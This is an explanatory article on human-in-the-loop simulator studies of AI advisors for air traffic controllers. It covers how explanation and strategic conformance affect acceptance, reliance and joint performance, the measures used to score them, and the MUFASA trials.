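# Human-in-the-loop simulation of AI advice: how explanation and conformance affect joint human-machine performance

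## What does a simulation with an operator and an AI advisor test?

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real people make the decisions in a simulated working environment. Researchers studying AI advice use this method to test how an operator and an AI advisor perform together. The operator is a trained person doing a realistic job, such as controlling air traffic, steering a ship or treating a patient in intensive care. The advisor is a system that proposes actions, which the operator can carry out, change or refuse. The researchers control what the advisor proposes and how much of its reasoning appears on the screen, then record what the operator does and how the situation turns out.

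In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" also means human oversight at any stage of building or running a model, such as labelling its training data. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this usage.

Much of the research on AI advice to trained operators concerns air traffic control. Controllers issue mandatory instructions that keep aircraft apart and move them efficiently towards their destinations. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers' current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what action to take. An AI advisor that did so would therefore change the part of the job that controllers still do themselves.

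### One encounter, step by step

Two airliners cruise at the same altitude and speed. Aircraft A flies east, aircraft B flies north, and they will reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment. Their closest point of approach, the smallest distance between them if both stay on course, is 0 nautical miles. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) uses exactly this kind of conflict because it is symmetric. Neither aircraft is easier to move out of the way, so the controller's choice reflects a preference more than the geometry.

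The controller has to act well before a collision threatens. En route, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These limits are called the separation minimum, and aircraft lose separation when they break both at once. The limits vary with the airspace. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Radar Separation*, a rule for controllers, permits 3 miles horizontally in some areas with good radar coverage, and the agency's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* generally requires 2,000 feet vertically above about 41,000 feet.

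Because the two paths meet at a right angle, the distance between the aircraft is always √2 times each aircraft's distance from the crossing. They lose separation when each is about 3.5 miles from the crossing. In the 2015 simulation, this happened 104 seconds after the start if nobody intervened. Both aircraft turned amber on the display 60 seconds before the loss of separation, then red, with an alarm, 30 seconds before it. Most participants first acted between those two warnings.

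When each aircraft is 20 miles from the crossing, the AI advisor displays an advisory, a single proposed action, to turn A 30 degrees right. The turn takes A behind B. If both then fly straight at equal speed, a turn of θ degrees made d miles before the crossing gives a closest point of approach of √2 × d × sin(θ/2), here 7.3 miles. A 15-degree turn would give only 3.7 miles, which is too little. Turning later also reduces the distance. At 14 miles from the crossing, the 30-degree turn gives only 5.1 miles.

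The controller compares the proposal with the plan they are already forming, which is extra work. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's public summary of the European project MAHALO, raises the point that with advisory systems in general, controllers must process the system's solution as well as devise their own.

Some simulators let the controller only accept or reject an advisory. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used a simulator with more options for the MAHALO trial with 34 controllers. A controller could adjust the advised heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or replace the turn with a climb or descent. Strictly, accepting an advisory means carrying it out as given, so researchers who also count adjusted advisories as accepted will report a higher acceptance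 rate for the same behaviour. The simulated aircraft then flies the controller's instruction, and the researchers can measure how long the decision took and how far apart the two aircraft passed.

### Sound advice that controllers refused

Turning A right is only one sound solution. The controller could also turn B left behind A, turn both aircraft slightly, or have one of them climb 1,000 feet. Conflict-resolution algorithms typically produce a single mathematically optimal solution, while controllers tend to settle quickly on a familiar one that is good enough.

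In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) traces the research question to this difference. Several decision aids had failed to gain controllers' acceptance in the preceding decades. Westin cites an earlier study in which Bolić concluded that controllers rejected the conflict-detection tool URET in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. The designers of another aid, the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA), tried to avoid this by drawing its proposals from a library of controllers' own strategies. Controllers generally received it well, but they spent much time searching its list of alternatives for one they liked. Preferences also differed by location, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring altitude changes.

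This history does not prove that the mismatch caused the refusals. Westin also lists inaccurate algorithms and frequent false warnings among the suspected causes, and a controller who rejects an unfamiliar solution from an unreliable tool may be prudent. To separate the two explanations, researchers need advice that is certain to be sound and to resemble the controller's own solution. In *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst proposed recording controllers as they solved conflicts by hand, then replaying their own solutions to them disguised as automated advice. The MUFASA trials grew out of that plan.

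### Conformance and transparency

Westin calls the match between an advisory and the solution or strategy the operator would have chosen strategic conformance, usually shortened to conformance. The definition covers both the solution and the apparent reasoning behind it. The reasoning is "apparent" because a controller cannot observe how an algorithm reaches a solution and can only infer this from the solution itself.

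Transparency is how much the display shows of the advisor's aims, reasons, expected results or uncertainty. An explanation is a particular text or graphic that gives reasons for an advisory, and it is one way to provide transparency. The MAHALO project's definition adds that the operator should be able to follow the advisor's inner process in human terms.

Conformance and transparency can vary separately in the same encounter. Suppose the controller usually turns A right, behind B. An advisory to do that, shown only as a line on the radar picture, conforms to the habit but isn't transparent. It becomes transparent if the display also marks the headings that would lead to a loss of separation and gives the expected 7.3 miles. An advisory to turn B left, shown only as a line, is neither conformal nor transparent. Adding a note that turning B adds less distance than turning A gives the controller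 a reason for the advice, though it still departs from the controller's plan. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) calls advice "perfect" if it has both qualities, "confusing" if it only conforms, "peculiar" if it is only transparent, and "stupid" if it has neither.

Explanation and conformance are more independent in the experiment's design than in the operator's experience. A controller may agree with the right turn for A, then learn from the explanation that the advisor was aiming for 6 miles of separation when the controller would want 9. The advised action still matches what the controller would do, but the reasoning behind it no longer seems to match the controller's own.

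### When trust, acceptance, reliance and performance come apart

Imagine a controller who has seen the advisor make mistakes and does not trust it. The controller has already decided to turn aircraft A 30 degrees right when the advisor proposes the same turn, and presses "accept". The aircraft pass 7.3 miles apart.

Here, trust, the operator's attitude towards the advisor, is low, but acceptance is complete. Joint performance, which is how well operator and advisor do the task together, is good. There is no reliance, because reliance means letting the advice determine the action, and this controller would have given the same instruction with the advisor switched off. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states that the level of reliance is undefined when the person and the AI recommend the same thing. A researcher can't identify reliance from a record of button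 presses alone and also needs to know what the operator would have done unaided, which is one reason many trials begin with a session of manual control.

People can also rely on AI more than their trust in it would suggest. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from turning to an expert. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the case of a person who distrusts a system but has to use it.

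Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the advice. In the encounter, a proposal to turn A 30 degrees right is right advice and a proposal to turn it 15 degrees is wrong advice, since the smaller turn leaves only 3.7 miles. The controller can follow or refuse either one:

| | Controller follows the advice | Controller refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (30 degrees, 7.3 miles) | Appropriate reliance: the aircraft stay separated | Underreliance: sound help goes to waste |
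| Wrong advice (15 degrees, 3.7 miles) | Overreliance: the aircraft lose separation | Appropriate reliance: the controller must find another solution |

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a pair's overall success rate cannot replace these four cells. A pair may do better because the operator has learned to tell right advice from wrong, or merely because the operator now follows a mostly accurate advisor more often. In the second case, the operator will do badly when the advisor fails.

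The table oversimplifies air traffic control in two ways. First, refusing wrong advice helps only if the controller's own solution is sound. Second, underreliance, or refusing good advice, often does little visible harm, because a conflict has many solutions and an experienced controller will usually find another, though this takes some time and effort.

Some trials also include only advice that works. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. This design suits a study of preference, but acceptance in such a trial cannot show whether the same controllers would have caught a bad advisory.

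### Why use a simulator

Simulation is less realistic than live operations, but researchers could not responsibly give a working controller wrong advice about real aircraft. Real traffic also never presents the same conflict twice, so a change in the controller's response might come from the traffic or from the explanation on the screen. A simulator can repeat the encounter exactly. Controllers may then recognise it and recall their earlier answer instead of solving the problem again, so the 2015 study mirrored the repeated scenario and hid it among dummy ones. Simulators also let people examine a run. The one in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) lets controllers take over individual aircraft, inspect an AI agent's planned manoeuvres and replay what happened.

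An online vignette study is cheaper than a simulator trial and can recruit far more people. Participants read a short case, see the AI's advice and give an answer. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars this way, with the advisor's accuracy fixed at 75 percent, a degree of control that few simulator trials achieve. But a vignette does not change while the participant thinks, and it is rarely tested on experts such as trained operators. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed had used novices.

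A researcher could also test the AI alone. Carvell and colleagues adapted the simulator exams that NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, sets for its trainees. An AI agent controls the traffic in three thirty-minute exercises while an instructor watches and grades it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They also call this human-in-the-loop testing, but their humans are examiners. Such a test can show whether an agent controls traffic competently, but not what a controller would do with its proposals. Even a competent controller and a competent agent may not perform well together. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

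Controllers may also object to an agent for reasons that a safety score would miss. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two of these agents. One agent treated an aircraft as a hazard because a faster one was gaining on it at 12 knots, which the controllers dismissed as "basically nothing". The paper concludes that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not win trust if it falls short of controllers' professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only watching. An operator who must answer an advisory before the aircraft turn red may behave differently.

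### Some vocabulary of experimental design

Suppose a trial compares advisories with and without explanations. In a between-participant design, one group of controllers sees advisories with explanations and another group sees them without. In a within-participant design, every controller sees both. The within-participant design suits this field because controllers are scarce and differ widely in how they work, and comparing each controller with themselves removes much of that variation. Its weakness is that controllers may perform differently with the second version because they have had practice or are bored.

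Researchers control for order effects by counterbalancing, which means varying the order across participants. In a common scheme called the Latin square, a third of the controllers see displays A, B and C in the order ABC, a third in the order BCA and a third in the order CAB, so each display comes first, second and last equally often.

When a trial varies two factors at once, such as conformance and transparency, its results include main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the other. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Suppose explanations raise acceptance from 60 to 80 percent when the advice differs from the controller's plan, but leave it at 90 percent when the advice matches. The main effect of explanation is then 10 percentage points, even though explanations add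 20 points in the first situation and none in the second.

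## How can joint performance and reliance be measured?

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of advisories that operators accept. A researcher can calculate it from the simulator's log without deciding whether any advisory was right, so it does not distinguish an operator who follows only good advice from one who follows all advice. Alekseyev (2019), in *When Acceptance Isn’t Enough*, describes a similar problem with whole tools, where users may accept one that brings little operational benefit and reject one that would have helped them a great deal.

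To learn more, researchers have to score each advisory as right or wrong, and the trial has to include some wrong ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an advisor is right in 80 of 100 encounters, and operators have only two options in each, such as intervening or leaving two aircraft alone. Rejecting wrong advice then always produces the right answer.

Without an explanation, the operators follow 76 of the 80 right advisories and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 76 + 8 = 84 outcomes right. With an explanation, they follow 72 right advisories and reject 14 wrong ones, so they get 72 + 14 = 86 right. Joint performance rises even though acceptance falls from 88 to 78 percent, so a researcher who treated acceptance as the goal would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

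The hit rate, H, is the share of correct advisories that operators follow, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advisories they follow. If r is the advisor's reliability, joint performance in a two-option task is r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − F).

Sensitivity and criterion are terms from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. Under the theory's assumptions, each advisory seems more or less sound to the operator, and right advisories seem sounder on average than wrong ones. The operator follows any advisory whose apparent soundness exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average apparent soundness of right and wrong advisories, in standard deviations. An operator with a d′ of zero can't tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. The operator leans towards following advice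 when c is negative and towards refusing it when c is positive.

To compute d′ and c, the researcher converts each rate with the function z, which gives the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25.

| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | advisories followed ÷ advisories shown | 88% | 78% |
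| Hit rate, H | right advisories followed ÷ right advisories shown | 95% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate, F | wrong advisories followed ÷ wrong advisories shown | 60% | 30% |
| Joint performance | right outcomes ÷ encounters | 84% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(H) − z(F) | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] | −0.95 | −0.38 |

The explanation made operators better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more reluctant to follow advice of either kind. The acceptance rate measures only the combined effect.

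These indices are limited by their assumption that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. If operators follow every right advisory, z is infinite and the researcher has to adjust the counts, usually by adding half an encounter to each. The false-alarm rate here also rests on only 20 wrong advisories, and a difference between 84 and 86 outcomes in 100 would be well within what chance could produce.

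### The same behaviour with a better advisor

If the advisor's reliability rises to 95 percent and both pairs of rates stay fixed, joint performance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 92.25 percent, without an explanation and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 89 percent, with one. The explanation now lowers joint performance instead of raising it, and both conditions do worse than the AI alone, which is right 95 percent of the time. The two conditions tie at a reliability of about 86 percent. The explanation helps only below that point, where the gain from catching more wrong advice outweighs the loss from following less right advice.

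Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a general limit for two-option tasks. If the AI is right r percent of the time, an operator who follows less than 2r − 100 percent of its advice cannot beat the AI working alone, however well they choose which advice to refuse. At 80 percent reliability the limit is 60 percent acceptance, and both groups in the example are well above it. At 95 percent reliability the limit is 90 percent, and the group with explanations would accept only 87 percent. That group would refuse 13 of every 100 advisories when only 5 are wrong, so at least 8 of the refusals would be mistakes, compared with the 5 errors the AI would make alone.

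The reversal depends on operators keeping the same criterion when the AI improves. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is ln[(1 − r)/r] ÷ d′. For the group with explanations, this is −0.77 at 80 percent reliability, so their actual criterion of −0.38 was already too cautious. At 95 percent reliability, the best criterion is −1.63. Operators who moved to it with the same sensitivity would be right about 95.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the AI. People do adjust to some extent. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and others in which participants relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one.

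A trial's result therefore applies only to the advisor reliability that the researchers used. If they publish H and F as well as overall performance, readers can at least calculate the performance that the same behaviour would produce with a more or less reliable advisor.

Performance alone can also be misleading. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, an advisor is right 70 percent of the time, and two different explanations each raise people's final accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. With the first explanation, people follow 30 percent of the advice instead of 50 percent, and all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90 percent and reject only correct advice.

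The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues produced a milder version of the second pattern. Explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, but the advice was mostly accurate, so following it more often was enough to raise the share of appropriate responses. In one comparison, participants corrected 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

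### What the operator would have done anyway

An operator who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can check this by asking for an answer before showing the advice and a final answer afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their 2026 review used this sequential procedure.

The researcher can use both answers to compute the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the advisor's answer. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is a finer measure. It is usually the distance from the first answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice. A controller who planned a 20-degree turn, saw an advisory for 30 degrees and then ordered 28 gave the advice a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. The measure is undefined when the plan and the advice are the same,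 and it makes little sense if the controller orders a climb instead of a turn.

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a pair of measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their own answer. Both exclude cases in which the advice confirmed the first answer.

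Suppose the operators in the worked example had first answered alone. They were right in 60 of the 80 encounters with right advice and in 16 of the 20 with wrong advice, so they would have scored 76 percent unaided. They disagreed with the advisor 36 times. If they never abandon an answer that the advisor confirms, the earlier counts give these figures:

| Measure | Formula | Without explanation | With explanation |
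|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 24/36 = 67% | 14/36 = 39% |
| RAIR | switches to right advice ÷ cases of a wrong first answer and right advice | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| RSR | right first answers kept ÷ cases of a right first answer and wrong advice | 8/16 = 50% | 14/16 = 88% |

The same behaviour can give different rates of "overreliance", depending on which cases are counted. Without an explanation, operators followed 12 of 20 wrong advisories, or 60 percent. In 4 of those 12 cases they had already chosen the wrong answer themselves, so the advice misled them in 8 of the 16 cases where it could have, or 50 percent. Raees and Papangelis list a third formula, which divides the same 8 cases by all 36 disagreements and gives 22 percent.

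There is no standard way to measure joint performance and reliance. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 relative self-reliance (RSR), but only 8 reported underreliance. Ten studies compared participants' final answers with the advice and ignored their first answers, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two classified all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers to separate the AI's benefits from its harms. Most studies also collected ratings such as trust or confidence.

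Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw the AI's prediction. For half the participants, the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. RAIR was 29.6 percent without the highlighting and 38.9 percent with it, a borderline significant difference. RSR was 71.9 percent without the highlighting and 69.5 percent with it, not a significant difference.

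Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would have lowered RSR significantly. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because RSR did fall slightly, and with standard errors of about 3 points in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.

Other explanations have had opposite effects on the two measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the features behind the AI's answer. But their RSR was between 1 and 25 percent lower than that of participants who saw no explanation. RAIR alone would have made examples look like a clear improvement.

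### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

An operator can lose points by following the advisor too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues separate these two kinds of loss by comparing the real decision-maker with ideal ones.

The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human's first answer, whichever is higher. In the worked example this is 80. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to be right. If this decision-maker could always pick correctly, the benchmark would be 96, because the human and the AI are both wrong in 4 encounters. The gap of 16 is the most that combining the human's and the AI's answers could add, and it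 is the unit for measuring losses.

The last step is to calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the advisor in exactly as many disagreements as the real operators did, but chooses the occasions perfectly. Without an explanation, the operators switched 24 times. The advisor was right in only 20 of the disagreements, so at least 4 switches had to be mistakes, and the best possible score is 92. The two losses follow:

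- Reliance loss, from following the advisor too often or too seldom, is (96 − 92)/16 = 0.25.
- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong occasions, is (92 − 84)/16 = 0.50.

With an explanation, the operators switched only 14 times, so they left at least 6 pieces of correct advice unused. The best possible score with 14 switches is 90, the reliance loss is 6/16 or about 0.38, and the discrimination loss is 4/16 or 0.25. The explanation halved the discrimination loss but turned slight over-reliance into larger under-reliance. The designer of this display should keep the explanation and encourage operators to follow the advisor more often.

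The benchmark of 96 is unrealistically high, because no real person could know which answer is right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper bound and obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best response to each group.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow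 the AI on, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little.

In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Researchers can compare the benchmark with the baseline before a trial. If the benchmark is barely higher, no explanation can make the pair much better than the AI alone.

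### Comparing the pair with the operator alone and the AI alone

A human-AI pair shows complementarity, or synergy, when it performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If it performs better than only the human alone, the effect is called augmentation. Testing for complementarity requires sessions in which operators handle equivalent traffic without advice, and runs in which the simulator carries out every advisory automatically.

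*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned in the previous section, is the standard reference. It covers 370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. Combinations did best in tasks where people already outperformed the AI and in content-creation tasks.

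*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and self-updating successor to that study, finds the same pattern in newer experiments. On average, human-AI pairs outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 effect sizes. They fall short of the better party alone by 0.35, but this average uses only 171 effect sizes because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular control room. The shortfall may also be partly an artefact. When an operator and an AI are about equally good, chance has probably raised the higher of their two scores a little in a small experiment, and the pair is compared with that score.

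Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what has to happen for a pair to beat both parties. If operators never depart from an answer they share with the AI, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- When operators keep their own answer against the advice, they are right more often than wrong. This puts the pair ahead of the AI alone.
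- When operators switch to the advice, they are right more often than wrong. This puts the pair ahead of the operator alone.

In the worked example without explanations, the pair scored 84, which is 4 more than the AI's 80, because operators kept a right answer 8 times and a wrong one 4 times. The pair also scored 8 more than the operators' own 76, because operators switched to a right answer 16 times and to a wrong one 8 times.

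Campagner and colleagues then examined seven sets of clinical data in which specialists had diagnosed cases before and after seeing an AI's opinion. In three, clinicians with AI advice were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of these, a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians alone were right in 79 percent of cases, the AI in 78 percent and the two together in 88 percent. In the other two, both in endoscopy, the gain over the more accurate party was about 1.5 and 3 percentage points. In the remaining four, the AI was 3 to 11 points more accurate than the clinicians, and the combined accuracy fell in between. Radiologists reading knee scans, for instance, wrongly kept their own answer 238 times and rightly kept it 202 times.

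Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The data fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one in which nobody becomes more deferential. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so a person who disagrees with it as often as before will be wrong more often, as happened in the worked example at 95 percent reliability.

A human-AI pair can also outperform an AI that is more accurate than the human if the human doesn't have to judge every piece of advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and people recruited online check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 percent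 of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing the raters the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3 percent. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a single session would have overstated it.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to using complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the human and the AI alone, as the sole criterion. It is purely relative, so an operator who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 65 percent would pass by reaching 70 percent together, which would be intolerable in air traffic control. It is also usually a yes-or-no verdict, so a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, even if the tiny gain took the operator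 far more time and effort. A good average can hide a group of cases in which the pair does badly. Researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so it does not help an operator decide whether to follow the advisory now on the screen.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep the comparison as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside its costs and its stability when the AI changes. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. An air traffic provider that must keep a controller in charge mainly needs to know whether the controller performs better with the advisor than alone. The AI-alone score becomes important when the provider is considering automating the task.

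### Why control tasks are harder to score

Nearly all of these measures come from classification tasks, in which each case has one right answer and the person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely tested them on other kinds of tasks. A controller who refuses an advisory has many other ways to keep the aircraft apart, and this can overturn the earlier results.

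We can keep the same hit and false-alarm rates but assume that a controller who refuses any advisory finds a safe solution 95 percent of the time. With an 80 percent reliable advisor, 87.4 percent of outcomes are then safe without explanations and 92.9 percent with them. With a 95 percent reliable advisor, the shares are 96.7 and 97.9 percent. Explanations now help at both levels because a controller who refuses right advice usually finds a safe solution anyway. The controller alone is now safe 95 percent of the time, which is better than the pair achieves with the less reliable advisor, with or without explanations. With the more reliable advisor, the pair does better than either the controller or the advisor alone in both conditions. The 95 percent assumed for the controller is probably too high, since a conflict that defeats the advisor may also be hard for the controller, and studying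 a bad advisory uses up time.

Often there is no single right advisory either. In the encounter between aircraft A and B, suppose A turns right 20 miles before the crossing, then turns back to rejoin its route 40 miles after leaving it. A 25-degree turn keeps the aircraft 6.1 miles apart and adds 4.1 miles to A's flight. A 30-degree turn keeps them 7.3 miles apart and adds 6.2 miles. Both turns are safe, but the sharper one is better only if a mile of extra separation is worth more than about 1.7 miles of extra flying. Controllers, airlines and algorithm designers may all weigh that trade-off differently. Workload also matters, because a wide margin lets the controller stop watching the pair sooner. A researcher who scores advisories against one optimal solution will count a controller's different priorities as underreliance.

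One remedy is to count an advisory as wrong only if it breaks a limit that everyone accepts, such as the separation minimum, and to report efficiency separately. Another is to set the weights for delay, separation and workload before the trial, then check whether the conclusions hold under other reasonable weights.

Asking for a prior answer is also harder in a control task. The traffic keeps moving while the controller states a plan, so the advisory arrives later and in a different situation. Asking also changes the controller's behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and Jain and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first can reduce overreliance. A trial that asks for a prior answer may therefore underestimate how much operators would rely on the advisor in ordinary use.

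An earlier session of manual control does not disturb the later task, but it works only to the extent that controllers solve the same conflict the same way twice. Schoeffer and colleagues also describe a statistical model that infers people's reliance without asking for a first answer. Tejeda and others developed the model and tested it on classifying everyday images, where a person's unaided accuracy is much easier to estimate than a controller's unaided plan.

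For these reasons, trials of control tasks usually need several measures of the outcome itself.

**Separation losses.** The number of times aircraft break the separation minimum is the most direct measure of safety. Experienced controllers lose separation so rarely that a short trial may record no losses in any condition, which does not prove the conditions equally safe. Researchers should also report the closest distance between aircraft, because with a 5-mile minimum a count treats 4.9 miles as a failure and 5.1 as a success.

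**Extra distance** is the length of the path flown minus the length of the planned route. The researcher has to follow the aircraft until it rejoins its route, or they will underestimate the distance added by a turn that delays the return. Climbs and descents add little distance but can burn fuel or take an altitude that another aircraft needs.

**Response time** is usually measured from when the advisory appears to the controller's first instruction. A short time can mean that the advice was easy to check or that nobody checked it, so times for correct and incorrect advice need to be reported separately. Encounters in which the controller never responds also need separate treatment, because excluding them makes the average response look faster.

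**Later corrections** are further instructions to the same aircraft after the conflict seemed settled, such as a second turn because the first was too small. A solution can also push one of the aircraft into the path of a third. A researcher who stops scoring when the first pair has passed will miss that new conflict and the work of resolving it.

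## Do operators prefer advice that matches their own solutions?

Controllers seem to prefer advice that matches their own solutions, but the evidence comes mainly from one trial. In MUFASA, a project within Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, researchers recorded sixteen controllers solving conflicts and later showed them their own solutions, presented as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted about 75 percent of these, compared with 57 percent of their colleagues' solutions. A smaller follow-up trial could not establish why controllers rejected some of their own solutions.

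### How researchers replay a controller's solution

Earlier decision aids imitated controllers' strategies with a model, and a model can always misjudge a particular controller. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by using no conflict-solving algorithm at all. Westin describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Controllers solve conflicts by hand. In the first trial, each of them worked through sixteen two-minute runs, in which four traffic situations appeared four times each.
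2. The researchers disguise the repeats by rotating the traffic picture and renaming the points where aircraft enter and leave the airspace.
3. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turn the recorded solutions into advisories.
4. The same controllers return and face the same conflicts, now with advisories that they believe come from an automated system.

A rotated conflict looks new but can be solved the same way, because a turn is relative to the aircraft's heading. If A flies east and B flies north, rotating the picture a quarter-turn clockwise makes A fly south and B fly east. A 30-degree right turn still takes A behind B. Other aircraft around the conflict also help disguise it. In the follow-up trial, the researchers also hid the four appearances of one conflict among six dummy runs. Controllers in the first trial said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

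Half of the advisories were conformal, meaning they replayed the controller's own solution. The other half used a colleague's successful but different solution to the same conflict, such as turning the other aircraft or changing its speed instead of its heading.

Both kinds of advisory were therefore sound human solutions, and they differed in whether the solution was the controller's own or a colleague's. However, the trial did not include solutions from an optimising algorithm, which a controller may find much stranger than a colleague's. The later MAHALO trial compared personal, group and optimised models.

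### The first MUFASA trial

The sixteen participants worked at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve were active en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their training and one worked in a tower. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience. The simulator ran at four times normal speed, all aircraft flew at the same altitude, and controllers could change only headings and speeds. They had 15 seconds to accept or refuse each advisory. The simulator carried out accepted advisories as given, and controllers who refused one could find another solution.

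When a controller left an advisory unanswered, the system dropped it under one rule and carried it out under the other. The researchers found no difference between the results under the two rules and merged them. Westin describes sixteen assisted runs per controller but counts 512 advisories, twice as many as those runs would give, presumably because each controller completed all sixteen under both rules.

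| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement rating, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when refusing | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. Refusals took longer than acceptances, and controllers refused more of their colleagues' solutions, which accounts for part of the gap in average response time. But controllers were also faster both to accept and to refuse their own solutions than their colleagues'.

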